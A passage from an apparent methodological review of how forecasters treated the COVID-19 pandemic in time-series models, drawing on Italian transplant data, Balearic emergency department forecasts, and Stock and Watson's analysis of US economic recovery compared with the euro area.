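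Filosi and colleagues describe Italian transplants from deceased donors as returning towards their earlier path, but their estimates fit that description only loosely. With a level term of −14.0 percent and annual growth of 4.3 percent, the series would regain its old level after about three and a half years but stay below its old trend. Alternatively, the level term may average a deep fall in 2020 with a fuller recovery later. A single dummy that stays at one until 2024 can't separate these cases, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't represent several waves.

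The evidence from emergency departments is less direct. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) deleted all visits from March 2020 to December 2021, trained their models on data up to February 2018, and tested them on 2022 without retraining. Errors were considerably larger than before the pandemic for the morning and afternoon shifts and for every age group, but not for the night shift.

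Deleting the pandemic data kept it out of the estimates, but 2022 still differed from 2017. The pandemic may not explain all of the deterioration. Visits had been growing steadily, and the models tested on 2022 were random forests, which average past outcomes and so can't predict values above those they have seen. Their forecasts would have worsened by 2022 even without the pandemic. Crisafulli and colleagues also couldn't test their ARIMA-type model on 2022, because it learns from the preceding 365 days, which they had deleted.

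### What returned to normal and what did not

Stock and Watson provide the best evidence on how the US economy as a whole behaved afterwards. They studied 128 monthly series on employment, spending, production and other real activity. Before the pandemic, three common factors described how these series moved together. Adding a single pandemic factor captured most of the strange behaviour of 2020 and 2021. The shock behind that factor closely followed the waves of COVID deaths, even though the researchers estimated it only from economic data. The factor was small after June 2021 and practically zero after January 2023.

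Stock and Watson used Andrews's end-of-sample test to check whether each series responded to the three ordinary factors from March 2023 to September 2024 as it had before the pandemic. The test rejected stability for 5 of the 128 series at the 5 percent level and for 11 at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 6 and 13 rejections. They admit that the test has low power with so short a period, so moderate changes in many series could have gone unnoticed.

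They also compared how shocks spread through the economy before and after. Three of the four responses they examined were about the same, and in the fourth, shocks to consumer spending faded faster than they used to. On the whole, these results support the economists who left the spring of 2020 out of their VARs and kept the old coefficients.

Estimated trend growth in GDP is also similar, at 2.4 percent a year at the end of 2019 and 2.5 percent in the third quarter of 2024. These estimates would somewhat understate a slowdown after 2019, because they are weighted averages in which each quarter gets 95 percent of the weight of the next. About 38 percent of the weight in the 2024 estimate still falls on quarters before 2020, so if growth had slowed by one percentage point, the estimate would have fallen by only about 0.6 points.

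The more surprising result is that GDP returned to its pre-recession trend, which had not happened in any other US recovery since 1960. A forecaster in 2020 who studied those recoveries would have concluded that lost output doesn't come back. The usual models projected a slow and incomplete recovery, based on good evidence that turned out not to apply to this recession.

Stock and Watson estimate that the last two rounds of stimulus, in early 2021, raised consumer spending by roughly 5.3 percent by the end of 2022. They call these estimates suggestive, but if they are roughly right, the shape of the recovery depended not only on the shock but also on laws that Congress had not yet passed when forecasters were deciding how to treat April 2020.

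Some US series did not return to their pre-pandemic paths. Federal debt rose by 17.4 percentage points to 124 percent of GDP between the first and third quarters of 2020, and the increase has persisted. The factor model does not capture the growth in demand for new homes in 2022 and 2023, especially in the South and West. Trend growth in spending on services rose from 2.0 to 2.5 percent a year. Life expectancy at age 35 was still well below its 2019 level in 2023.

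Recoveries also differed across economies. Euro area GDP did not return to its earlier trend, and Norwegian consumption grew more slowly than before even after it had rebounded. This is a problem for Boug and colleagues' suggestion to choose a correction by the type of event. The same pandemic looks like a passing shock in US GDP and a lasting loss in euro area GDP, so a forecaster who applied the rule "pandemics are additive" to both would have been right only about the US.
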